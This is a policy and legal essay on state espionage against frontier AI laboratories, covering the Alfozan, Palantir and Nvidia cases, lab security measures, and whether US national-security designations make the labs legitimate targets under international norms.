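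Prosecutors then alleged links to Saudi Arabia. In a memo arguing for Alfozan's detention, they wrote that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. Prosecutors also alleged in the memo that a Saudi military official booked and paid for Alfozan's family's flight out of the country after the arrest. They also accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

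These allegations could describe a spy working for a state, but most of them could also describe an engineer with well-connected friends and a job offer at home. As of October, the government had not said whether Alfozan acted alone or for a foreign government, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

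The case for state involvement looked weaker by late November. Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors opposed his release and replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation complete. Alfozan has not been convicted of anything, and on 24 November a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

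Whoever planted the device chose a room that executives used for briefings with government officials. The complaint lists "government engagements" among the confidential subjects discussed there, along with research and product plans. This suggests one way a designation could make a lab more attractive to spies. As a company works more closely with officials, its meetings cover more government secrets as well as its own.

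In the case involving Palantir, an American software and defence company, the US government has directly accused Russia. Prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian, with acting as an agent of Moscow. They allege that he compiled dossiers on employees and their families and photographed laptop screens outside cafés near the company's offices, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). An FBI counterintelligence official said the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded him. The indictment does not name Palantir, but its description fits the company.

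The Justice Department gave Palantir's help to Ukraine as the motive for the alleged stalking of its employees, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). If the charges are true, Russia targeted the company because of its software's role in the war. Russia would have had that motive even if the United States had no policy on frontier models, which Palantir is not known for building. The same could happen to a frontier laboratory whose models run on military networks.

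The third case concerns Nvidia, which designs the chips that most laboratories use. The company began investigating whether a Chinese spy had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, through a relationship with a business executive. The *New York Times* had reported that American intelligence had determined she was gathering information for Beijing, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson rejected the claim, according to PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). Such a finding would be serious evidence, but the public has only a second-hand account of it, without the underlying material. China would also have had good reason to want information about Nvidia's chips since at least 2022, when the United States restricted their sale.

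### Why a longer list does not prove more spying

Counting the cases before and after October 2024 gives a misleading picture, because the public learns of only some attempts. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = attempts × share detected × share made public

The number of publicly known cases of spying on AI laboratories can rise even if spies make no more attempts. Suppose spies made 20 attempts in 2023, the companies detected a tenth of them, and half of those became public. The public would know of one. If the companies detected four-tenths in 2026, with everything else unchanged, the public would know of four. The number of known cases could also stay the same while attempts doubled, if spies hid them better.

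Detection of spying on AI labs probably improved. The review Biden ordered in NSM-25 was meant to improve it, and by October 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel was calling the protection of American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". An agency with that priority will investigate incidents it might once have left to a company's lawyers. So a designation can increase the number of known cases even if it has no effect on foreign intelligence services.

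Officials may also describe the same incident differently. On the day prosecutors unsealed an eavesdropping charge against Alfozan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the case showed why winning the AI race was "a national security prerogative". OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public because executives did not consider it a threat to national security, but three years later it took a hidden device to the FBI within days.

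Cases can also take years to surface. Almost two years passed between Ding's first copying and his indictment. Any state that copied a laboratory's weights in 2025 without being caught would not appear in the table. Successful spies have the most reason to stay quiet, and victims trying to attract customers or investors often have reason to as well.

The models also became more valuable over the same years. ChatGPT did not exist when Ding began copying files. By 2026, according to Feith, the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment were at risk. Anthropic had also built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. A foreign intelligence service that followed the technology would have become more interested each year even without the White House's designations.

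Comparing the laboratories with similar companies that no designation covered could help separate the two effects. If attempts to spy on the laboratories rose faster than attempts on those companies after October 2024, the designation would be a plausible cause. That comparison is nearly impossible because Biden applied NSM-25 to the whole American "AI ecosystem" and to related sectors such as chip design on the same day. Foreign laboratories might serve as the comparison group instead, but few were as valuable, and their governments were issuing their own AI strategies.

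The evidence from China is also inconclusive. In December 2024, seven years after Beijing began calling AI strategic, CNCERT accused the United States of hacking but did not mention an AI laboratory. Foreign agencies may have ignored Chinese laboratories, they may have spied on them without being caught, or Beijing may have chosen not to disclose the spying.

Texts issued by the spying state are more directly linked to spying. Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders American intelligence to collect on foreign AI, and agencies that comply will collect more. Ding quoted Chinese industrial policy in his presentation. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi royal told Alfozan about a new AI programme in Saudi Arabia. In each case, the incentive came from the country that wanted the technology, regardless of how the target's government had designated it.

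### How the laboratories guard themselves

The laboratories now run much of their own counterintelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and protects parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security, appointed in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta bars employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

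Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months before Biden signed NSM-25. Anthropic set up its national security advisory council in 2025, with members including David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. People with this background know how foreign intelligence services work, but they also help companies sell to the government, so their appointments are only partial evidence that the labs feared spies.

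OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". The statement has no legal effect, but it shows that the company has adopted the official view of its work. That view gives OpenAI a stronger claim to the government's help. It also makes it harder for the company to complain that a foreign intelligence service is wrong to treat it as a strategic business rather than an ordinary one.

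In a filing with the US securities regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors, so the filing is stronger evidence that such applications happened than a press release would be. But Anthropic did not say who the applicants were. North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at many Western companies, often for the wages, so a fake applicant may not be trying to steal a model.

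The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells companies intelligence about state threats, told the newspaper that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. Strider sees more such cases than most observers, but it profits when customers take the threat seriously.

Guards and turnstiles would not have kept out Alfozan, an engineer who already worked in the building. He had no authority to use the executive conference room or attend meetings there, but security cameras recorded him near it on several dates before staff found the device. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls slow research, because engineers learn a good deal from colleagues on other projects.

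### Proposals for the government to take over part of the defence

Feith thinks that no private company can match the intelligence and hacking abilities of a hostile state. He wants a lasting "security compact" in which the government would give laboratories classified warnings, help vet their staff and respond quickly to intrusions. In return, the laboratories would have to meet serious standards for internal access, monitoring and outside suppliers. The partnerships that Trump ordered in June 2026 offer much of the same help, but only to companies that choose to join, and without requiring them to meet those standards.

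Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". This makes good economic sense, because a laboratory whose model weights are stolen bears the commercial loss, while the whole country bears any military one. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore spend too little on protection.

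The government's efforts to protect AI companies also have shortcomings. Defense One noted after the July hearing that the White House had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum technology. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives call the help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). Companies that report suspicious approaches and hear nothing back will probably report fewer of them.

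Feith's most original proposal is for intelligence agencies to identify when a little-known start-up crosses a "counterintelligence threshold", meaning that its technology has become important enough for China to want it. The government would then offer the company a named contact, warnings and a voluntary security assessment. It would impose stronger duties only if the company received classified information or sensitive contracts.

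A designation is most likely to attract spies to little-known companies. Foreign services did not need NSM-25 to find OpenAI, but they may never have heard of a company with 12 employees and a promising new chip. Publishing the names of companies that had crossed the threshold would save those services a great deal of searching. A secret list would avoid that problem as long as it wasn't stolen.

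## Whether the designations make AI labs legitimate targets

Thieves were targeting AI companies before the US government gave those companies any special status, so the designations did not create the danger. They might still change how governments judge the thieves. One argument is that when a government declares a commercial technology decisive for its security, it turns the companies that make it into ordinary intelligence targets and has little ground to complain when foreign spies target them.

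No official or scholar seems to have made the full argument that the designations make AI laboratories legitimate targets for spying. Its parts come from an older dispute over economic espionage and from newer writing on AI and deterrence. Whether the argument works depends on what "legitimate" means. It could mean that international law does not forbid the spying, that the spying state's own rules allow it, that it falls outside the 2015 commitment between the United States and China, or that the victim's government accepts it as normal.

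### What a government concedes by calling AI vital

If China's Ministry of State Security copied the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model, and the United States accused Beijing of breaking its promise not to steal business secrets to help companies, Chinese diplomats could cite American documents in reply. Biden wrote that foreign states want American AI for their own national security goals, and Trump's advisers said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would gain military benefits. A state that believes these claims has a defensive reason to find out what its rival has built, and perhaps to copy it. The diplomats could also argue that a government can't call a model decisive for its security and then treat it as only a trade secret.

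This answer is weak because the 2015 commitment depends on the thief's motive, and the victim's view of its own property is poor evidence of that motive. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies that included US Steel. Four years later, Trump imposed tariffs on foreign steel, citing national security. His decision was not evidence that the hackers had wanted US Steel's secrets for military purposes.

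A designation has some relevance when a thief's purpose is unknown, because outsiders must then guess it from how the stolen item could be used. An army, for example, has more use for a model that finds software flaws than for a company's customer list. But that guess depends on what the model can do, and a foreign agency would learn more about Claude's military value from an afternoon of testing than from a presidential memorandum.

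The companies also had less protection to lose than the conversion argument implies. Catherine Lotrionte, a former CIA lawyer who studies cyber conflict, defines economic espionage as a state's use of its intelligence services to steal from another country's private sector for the benefit of its own companies, according to the Strauss Center's *A Conversation on Economic Espionage with Catherine Lotrionte* (2021). The summary of a 2021 podcast with her, *Cyber Economic Espionage*, adds that such theft is "not for the benefit of the state". By that definition, theft for a state's military was never economic espionage, even if the victim made only civilian products.

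The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) made a similar point when the commitment was new. Leading American commentators had wrongly described it as an agreement to stop collecting economic intelligence. Neither the commitment nor the American rule on trade secrets therefore prohibited theft for a military purpose, even from an AI laboratory without a designation.

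### The American example

The conversion argument also rests on how the United States treats foreign AI. In section 4(e) of his June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered American intelligence to prioritise collection on foreign AI that threatens national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. If the threat that a cheap Moonshot AI model poses to American competitiveness can justify American collection, Chinese officials can use the same reasoning to justify collection on OpenAI.

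Biden had also treated watching foreign technology as ordinary security work. In section 1(b) of his 2024 memorandum, he wrote that with each technological shift, American security institutions had developed new systems for "tracking and countering adversaries' attempts to wield cutting-edge technology".

The practice is much older than either memorandum. In *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (2015), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, collected American officials' admissions about it. In 1991 Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, expected that the United States would have to spy on friendly countries that were economic competitors. In 2000 another former director, James Woolsey, acknowledged that it stole economic secrets from foreign companies, mainly about sanctions, bribery and dual-use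 technologies. Biden's 2023 order called the largest AI models "dual-use", so that last category would now plausibly include them.

The only limit officials admitted in 2013 was narrow. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said the United States did not steal foreign trade secrets on behalf of American companies, or give those companies what it collected, to make them more competitive or profitable. As Goldsmith noted, this wording allows the theft of trade secrets for other reasons. It even allows an agency to give a stolen secret to an American company, as long as the aim is not commercial gain.

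Goldsmith (2014), in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle*, discusses an example that officials gave the *New York Times* to explain the line between permitted and forbidden economic spying. The NSA could not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing, but it could spy on European trade negotiators to help American ones, which would help American industry indirectly. Goldsmith added that it could also spy on Airbus to analyse the French economy. He knew of no legal basis for this distinction. He thought it suited a country with a lot of intellectual property and very capable spies, and that China, in the opposite position, naturally saw it as self-serving.

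The same interests apply to AI. The United States has the most capable closed models, so it has the most to lose from thefts that help competitors, and its agencies benefit from being free to spy on Chinese laboratories. This is an inference from Goldsmith's account, which he wrote long before frontier AI became an espionage target.

One defense of the American position is that industrial espionage is a distinct wrong because trade secrets protect investment. Peter Swire, a professor of law and privacy who had advised Obama on surveillance, made this argument, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*. A company often has to spend heavily before it has anything to patent or sell, and it will spend less if a foreign state can give the results to a competitor.

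*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines publicly disclosed espionage against American companies from 1995 to 2024 and finds evidence that the harm is large. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years, and exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60% over a decade. Companies that spies had targeted without success showed no such decline, which suggests that the theft caused the damage and that the victims were not simply in trouble already. Publicly disclosed cases may be worse than average, so the figures could overstate the typical loss.

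Much of that harm presumably comes from rivals using what the spies took. An army that keeps a stolen model on its own network takes no customers from the company that built it. So there is a reason besides American self-interest to treat theft for a competitor as worse than theft for an army, although an army's use of the model may harm the country far more than any lost sales.

The other answer is that the American example justifies only the same conduct by other countries. Trump told his agencies to study foreign AI. He did not tell them to give DeepSeek's training methods to OpenAI, and the competitive-advantage rule still forbids the NSA to collect for that purpose. A Chinese official could cite section 4(e) to excuse studying OpenAI, but not to excuse passing its secrets to DeepSeek.

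Goldsmith's complaint that the line has no legal basis is also weaker now, because an executive order that binds American signals intelligence has included the line since 2022. Rascoff (2015), a law professor, argued that intelligence agencies can develop law-like rules without outsiders imposing them, which seems a fair description of this rule's history. But a rule that a state writes for itself does not bind other states, so it cannot settle what China's spies may do.

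Another weakness of the conversion argument is that it matters only to someone who already thinks commercial theft is wrong and security theft is acceptable. France and China have historically not drawn that distinction, according to Lotrionte. A government that does not draw it needs no designation to justify the theft, and a designation would not change the view of a lawyer who thinks all intrusion into foreign networks violates sovereignty. The argument is mainly useful for accusing the United States of inconsistency.

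### Officials who shrug at spying

American officials have often been relaxed about being spied on. After the 2015 theft of federal personnel records, Michael Hayden called the files a legitimate target and said he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without thinking twice or asking permission (Wittes, 2015, *Michael Hayden*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel chiefs draw distinction between digital espionage and malicious hacks* reported that Clapper reminded a House committee the same year of the saying about people who live in glass houses.

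Trump has gone further. When the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo complained in a 2025 interview that China had hacked American telecommunications and stolen intellectual property, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do" (The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*). After meeting Xi in May 2026, he told reporters that the two had discussed each other's cyberattacks and spying, and that "we spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026)).

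These remarks make American protests sound less sincere, but they don't establish that Washington accepts the theft of model weights. Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* noted that Clapper told senators the theft of personnel records was different from stealing American companies' secrets to benefit another country's industry. When he spoke of glass houses, the White House was considering sanctions on Chinese entities for stealing trade secrets. Trump's answer to Bartiromo is more awkward because her list included intellectual property, but she had named several things and he did not say which he meant. His reply also did not change the order that forbids American agencies to steal for companies.

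The US government has consistently responded to thefts from AI companies with hostility. It prosecuted the Google engineer Linwei Ding, and its security agencies called Chinese distillation campaigns malicious. It has shown no public sign of regarding such conduct as ordinary statecraft.

The comparison with personnel records could become closer under section 5(b) of the 2026 memorandum, in which Trump told officials to begin setting up a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government, who would help with federal problems when needed. Some would presumably work at frontier laboratories. A list of those people, with their skills and clearances, would be a government secret very like the files that Hayden considered legitimate targets, even if it were stored on a company's server.

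### Guarding something does not invite its theft

In the designations that concern foreign espionage, the American government mostly promises to protect AI labs from it. Such promises may alert spies to the labs' value, but it would be odd to read them as permission to target the labs.

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state's valid consent can make an otherwise unlawful act lawful, but only if the consent covers that act. A memorandum that orders agencies to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats cannot sensibly count as consent to those threats.

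The label by itself is also weak evidence that the laboratories are legitimate targets. Feith used it when he told Congress that the government should help defend them, but a Chinese reader could accept his description of the technology and conclude that China should target them.

Those who argue that the designations convert AI labs into legitimate targets can fairly respond that they never claimed the United States had consented, only that Washington should not be surprised. That much narrower claim is probably right, but it does not show that the labs are legitimate targets, unless "legitimate" means only that spies can be expected to try.

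A designation may lead the victim's government to punish the theft of an asset more harshly, even if officials find the theft easier to understand, now that the FBI treats protecting American AI as a high priority.

"Legitimate" can also mean morally justified. Bellaby's *The Ethics of Economic Espionage* starts from the idea that intelligence work is ethically valuable because it protects people from harm, though collecting intelligence usually harms someone else. On that approach, a spy who reads a laboratory's files to learn whether its next model could help make a pathogen has a better case than one who wants to save a competitor the cost of training. The danger to people would matter far more than how a president had described the company.

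### Spying to find out whether a rival is about to win

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the plainest prediction that states will spy on AI laboratories, and it does not rely on designations. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country approached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rivals would see the project as a threat to their security and act to stop it.

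Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as the first step, because a state has to learn how far a rival's project has got and where its weak points are before it can decide whether to interfere. The state might then move to sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. They consider it implausible that security could keep out a superpower.

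This supports part of the conversion argument. If a laboratory's progress could decide the balance of power, a foreign government has a security reason to follow it, and private ownership makes little difference. But that reason comes from what the laboratory might build, so Beijing would have had it as soon as the models became good enough, even if Washington had never issued a memorandum. The three authors are also forecasting how states will behave, not arguing that the behaviour would be lawful or that victims should put up with it.

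In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument for deterrence into separate claims and tests them. The argument depends on states fearing that a rival with superintelligence would threaten their survival, and on their being willing to use force in time. A government that doubts either claim may still want to know what the laboratories are doing, since spying is far less risky than an attack. There is therefore a stronger case for expecting espionage than for expecting sabotage.

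The Cold War offers a precedent for going further and accepting some surveillance of strategic weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites. Each side was safer if the other could count its missiles. A similar argument could apply to AI, since a government that can see that its rival is not about to win has less reason to panic. But the superpowers accepted satellite surveillance by treaty, years after both had called their missiles vital. Washington and Beijing have no such treaty on AI, and spying on AI labs can involve reading people's email, which satellites don't do.

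### What calling infrastructure "critical" does

In cybersecurity, states have used labels to claim more protection for what they label, the opposite of what one would expect if the conversion argument were right. The best example is a norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, recommended that no state conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it to serve the public. The United States had wanted this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*.

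The label matters because each state decides what counts as critical in its own territory. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) confirmed this and added that designating infrastructure as critical can help to protect it. Its examples included energy, water, health care, finance and telecommunications, and it said that states could designate others. It also called critical infrastructure a national asset, and nobody took this to mean that power stations had become legitimate targets.

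So there is no general rule that naming something as vital exposes it. However, the analogy does not help AI laboratories against the copying of model weights, because the norm concerns damage and impairment. A spy who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, and customers can keep using the model without noticing anything. The norm would apply much better to an attack that shut down a data centre and cut off the hospitals that relied on its models.

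The norm also adds no new ban on conduct that international law otherwise allows. The 2015 experts called all their norms voluntary and non-binding, and wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit what is consistent with international law. They limited this one to a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". If copying files from a foreign company is lawful, as the prevailing view holds, designating the company as critical infrastructure would not make the copying unlawful.

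In 2015 the United States was promoting one norm on critical infrastructure and another on the theft of intellectual property, Just Security reported. The infrastructure norm depends on what the victim is, while the theft norm depends on whether the thief intends to give companies a competitive advantage. American officials evidently knew how to write a rule based on the victim's status, but they did not write one for trade secrets.

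The AI designations also do not amount to a critical infrastructure designation. The United States recognises 16 critical sectors, including communications and the defence industrial base. AI is not a sector of its own, though a laboratory with military contracts or a large cloud business might fall within an existing one. Feith described a routine fault in Northern Virginia after which about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand moved off the grid and onto backup power, causing voltage swings as far away as Chicago. He wants the government to treat large data centres as critical grid infrastructure. If it did so, the UN norm would give it a better basis for objecting to an attack on those buildings, but not for objecting to the theft of files stored in them.

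It is less clear that the norm protects a cluster that only trains models, even from sabotage. The norm covers infrastructure that provides services to the public, and a model still in training does not yet provide any. A government could reply that the same building also runs finished models for customers. The UN reports do not address whether the norm covers training clusters.

### Why sabotage is a different matter

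Different rules apply once an intruder does more than copy files. Someone inside a laboratory's network might corrupt the training data, alter the weights so that the model fails on certain tasks, or interfere with the cooling of the chips. Sabotage of this kind might count as a prohibited use of force. A 2013 ASIL article stated that no government regarded cyber espionage of any kind that way.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a comparable attack, in which intelligence officers tamper with the supply chain of an industrial control system, gain access to a foreign power grid and later bring it down, causing long blackouts. The legal questions are whether the operation was a use of force, an unlawful intervention in the other state's affairs or a violation of its sovereignty. An attack that wrecked a large data centre would raise the same questions. The answers would depend largely on the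 damage. Calling the data centre a strategic asset would not make it lawful to destroy in peacetime.

Spying and sabotage look alike at first because both may begin with the same kind of break-in. An engineer who finds an intruder in the training cluster can't tell whether they came to copy the model's weights or to damage them. A government that has called the cluster vital to national security is more likely to assume sabotage. Designation therefore creates a risk for both sides, because it could turn the discovery of ordinary spying into a crisis.

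The Norwegian government describes cyber espionage as an operation whose purpose and effect are limited to collecting information for use by the authorities. It considers such espionage "not in itself illegal under international law", though aspects of an operation could still break specific rules. An operation in which an intruder reads files and later deletes them no longer fits this description.

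### Four operations, before and after a designation

The table shows the effect of a designation in four cases of spying over computer networks. China is the spying state in the first three and the United States in the last. "Designation" means that the victim's government has called frontier AI a national security matter, except where the table mentions an order by the spying state.

| Operation | Forbidden by international law? | Allowed by the spying state's own rules? | Outside the 2015 commitment? | Accepted by the victim's government? |
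|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an American lab's email to judge its progress | Not on the prevailing view; no change | China has no known public limit; no change | Yes; no change | Doubtful before, a little likelier after |
| Copying weights for the Chinese armed forces | Not on the prevailing view; no change | China has no known public limit; no change | Yes; no change | Unlikely before and after |
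| Copying weights and giving them to a Chinese company so that it can compete | Not on the prevailing view, though Lotrionte's argument could apply; no change | China has no known public limit; no change | No, it is a breach; no change | No; no change |
| US collection on a private Chinese lab for security reasons | Not on the prevailing view; no change | Yes, if it serves an approved priority; easier since the US order of June 2026 | Yes; no change | No; no change |

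Suppose Chinese officers read an American laboratory's email and learn that its latest training run has failed and that its next model will be six months late. They report this only to the leadership. The messages are confidential business information, which the 2015 commitment covers, but taking them falls outside the commitment, with or without a designation, because the officers did not do it to help a company.

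The designation matters most to how American officials would react. Before it, they could describe the laboratory as a private business that had done nothing to interest a foreign government. That description is hard to maintain once the President has tied the laboratory's progress to the country's security and the company discusses its plans with the NSA. Some officials might privately react as Clapper and Hayden did in 2015. No official has expressed that reaction about an AI laboratory, so the small shift shown in the table is an inference.

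If the Chinese military copies a model's weights to help it find flaws in American networks, the commitment does not cover that purpose. The case also fits the Norwegian description, because the authorities are the ones using the model. An American agency could do the same to a foreign laboratory under the trade-secret clause, provided the operation met the order's other conditions.

Even if a designation made AI labs legitimate targets, the United States would not ignore theft from them. In 2016 an American court sent Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, to prison for conspiring to hack defence contractors and steal data on military aircraft. The data was clearly military, and the United States still treated the theft as a serious crime. If a lab had been designated, officials would talk less about stolen property and more about a threat to American forces.

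The commitment forbids spies from stealing a model's weights and giving them to a Chinese company to save it the cost of training its own model. The American designation gives China no defence, because the company gains the same advantage with or without it.

A designation might slightly help a state whose AI models are stolen. Lotrionte argues that economic espionage can violate the rule against intervention in another state's affairs if the theft is so massive that it effectively stops a country from competing in world markets. The victim could then take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would normally break its own obligations. The theft of a single model would probably not meet that test, and many lawyers doubt that secret copying is coercive at all. But a government that had already explained why AI mattered to its whole economy could make this argument more easily.

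American agencies could spy on a Chinese AI company whether or not China had called AI strategic. An article on Lawfare, an American website on national security law, presumed that the United States gathers intelligence from foreign private defence firms, and the NSA's reported targets included Huawei. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so the agencies would mostly want information about their methods, plans and links to the military.

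Before June 2026, American intelligence officers who wanted to target an AI laboratory had to connect it to an approved intelligence priority, such as foreign military capabilities. Trump's memorandum then ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI itself. The order makes such an operation easier to justify but not automatic, because the NSA's existing limits still apply.

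This is the clearest change in the table, and it came from a text issued by the state doing the spying. China's 2017 plan and Xi's speeches had no comparable effect, although an American analyst might cite them to argue that a laboratory mattered. Beijing has not become more accepting either. According to Trump, Xi raised American attacks on China at their meeting in May 2026.

### One file for an army and a company

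Most real thefts would be less clear-cut than these four cases. In the hardest case, Chinese military hackers copy a model's weights, the army uses them to plan cyber operations, and a Chinese technology company uses the same weights to improve its chatbot.

AI makes this problem worse than it was for older technology. A stolen drawing of a fighter's engine is of limited use to a washing machine maker, but the same general-purpose model can write attack code for a soldier and answer a shopper's questions without being altered. Copying the model costs almost nothing. The military may also need a company's help, since companies have many of the engineers and chips required to run a very large model.

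The commitment does not specify whether helping companies must be the state's only or main purpose. On the most natural reading, a state that steals model weights partly to help a company breaches the commitment, even if its military purpose mattered more. On a looser reading, only the main purpose counts, and a state could defend itself by showing that it would have stolen the weights for its army anyway.

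A designation could matter under the looser reading. If Washington has called the model vital to its security and put it on military networks, China can more easily argue that the army is the main customer and the chatbot is secondary. Under the stricter reading, the designation makes no difference because the intent to help the company remains. Neither government has published an interpretation that settles the question, and the commitment provides no court to decide it.

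Read literally, the promise may also fail to cover weights that are stolen for military use and later given to a company. If the army steals the weights in January and an official decides in June to let a company have them, the theft involved no commercial intent and the handover is not a new theft. A state could exploit this by not involving its commercial officials until the theft was complete.

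The American rule has a similar difficulty with defence contractors that also sell commercial AI. If an agency gave such a contractor a Chinese model's design to help it build a defence against the model, its engineers would still know the design if they later worked on the contractor's commercial products. China could also say that it had given a design to a technology company for defensive purposes.

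A state might also argue that helping its AI companies serves a security purpose. Trump's memorandum puts economic security and strategic competitiveness beside national security, and China's leaders want private companies to lead national technology projects. By this reasoning, if a strong domestic AI industry protects the country, then stealing to strengthen that industry does too. Accepting this argument would eliminate the distinction between commercial and security espionage.

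The written rules suggest that a national security designation does not justify stealing from an AI lab to help a company. The commitment forbids theft intended to strengthen a company, even if the company's success is only a means of strengthening the country. The American order likewise bars collecting intelligence to give American companies or industries a competitive business advantage, and makes no exception for industries that matter to national security. The argument that all economic matters are now security matters may appeal to officials, but the current rules don't support it.

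Goldsmith thought in 2015 that American practice allowed spying to help the country's companies in general, but not a particular one. That distinction would be hard to apply to frontier AI, which has so few leading companies that intelligence to help "American AI" would mostly help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 2022 order is worded more strictly than the practice Goldsmith described, since it names industries as well as companies. The 2015 commitment also mentions commercial sectors.

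Proving who stole the weights and why would be difficult. The American laboratory might notice that a Chinese chatbot had begun to make the same unusual mistakes as its own unreleased model. That would suggest copying, though distillation can have a similar effect when the original is on sale. It would not show who took the weights or what the hackers' commanders wanted at the time. The army's use of the weights would leave even less evidence, so the public might see only the commercial use of a theft that also served the military.
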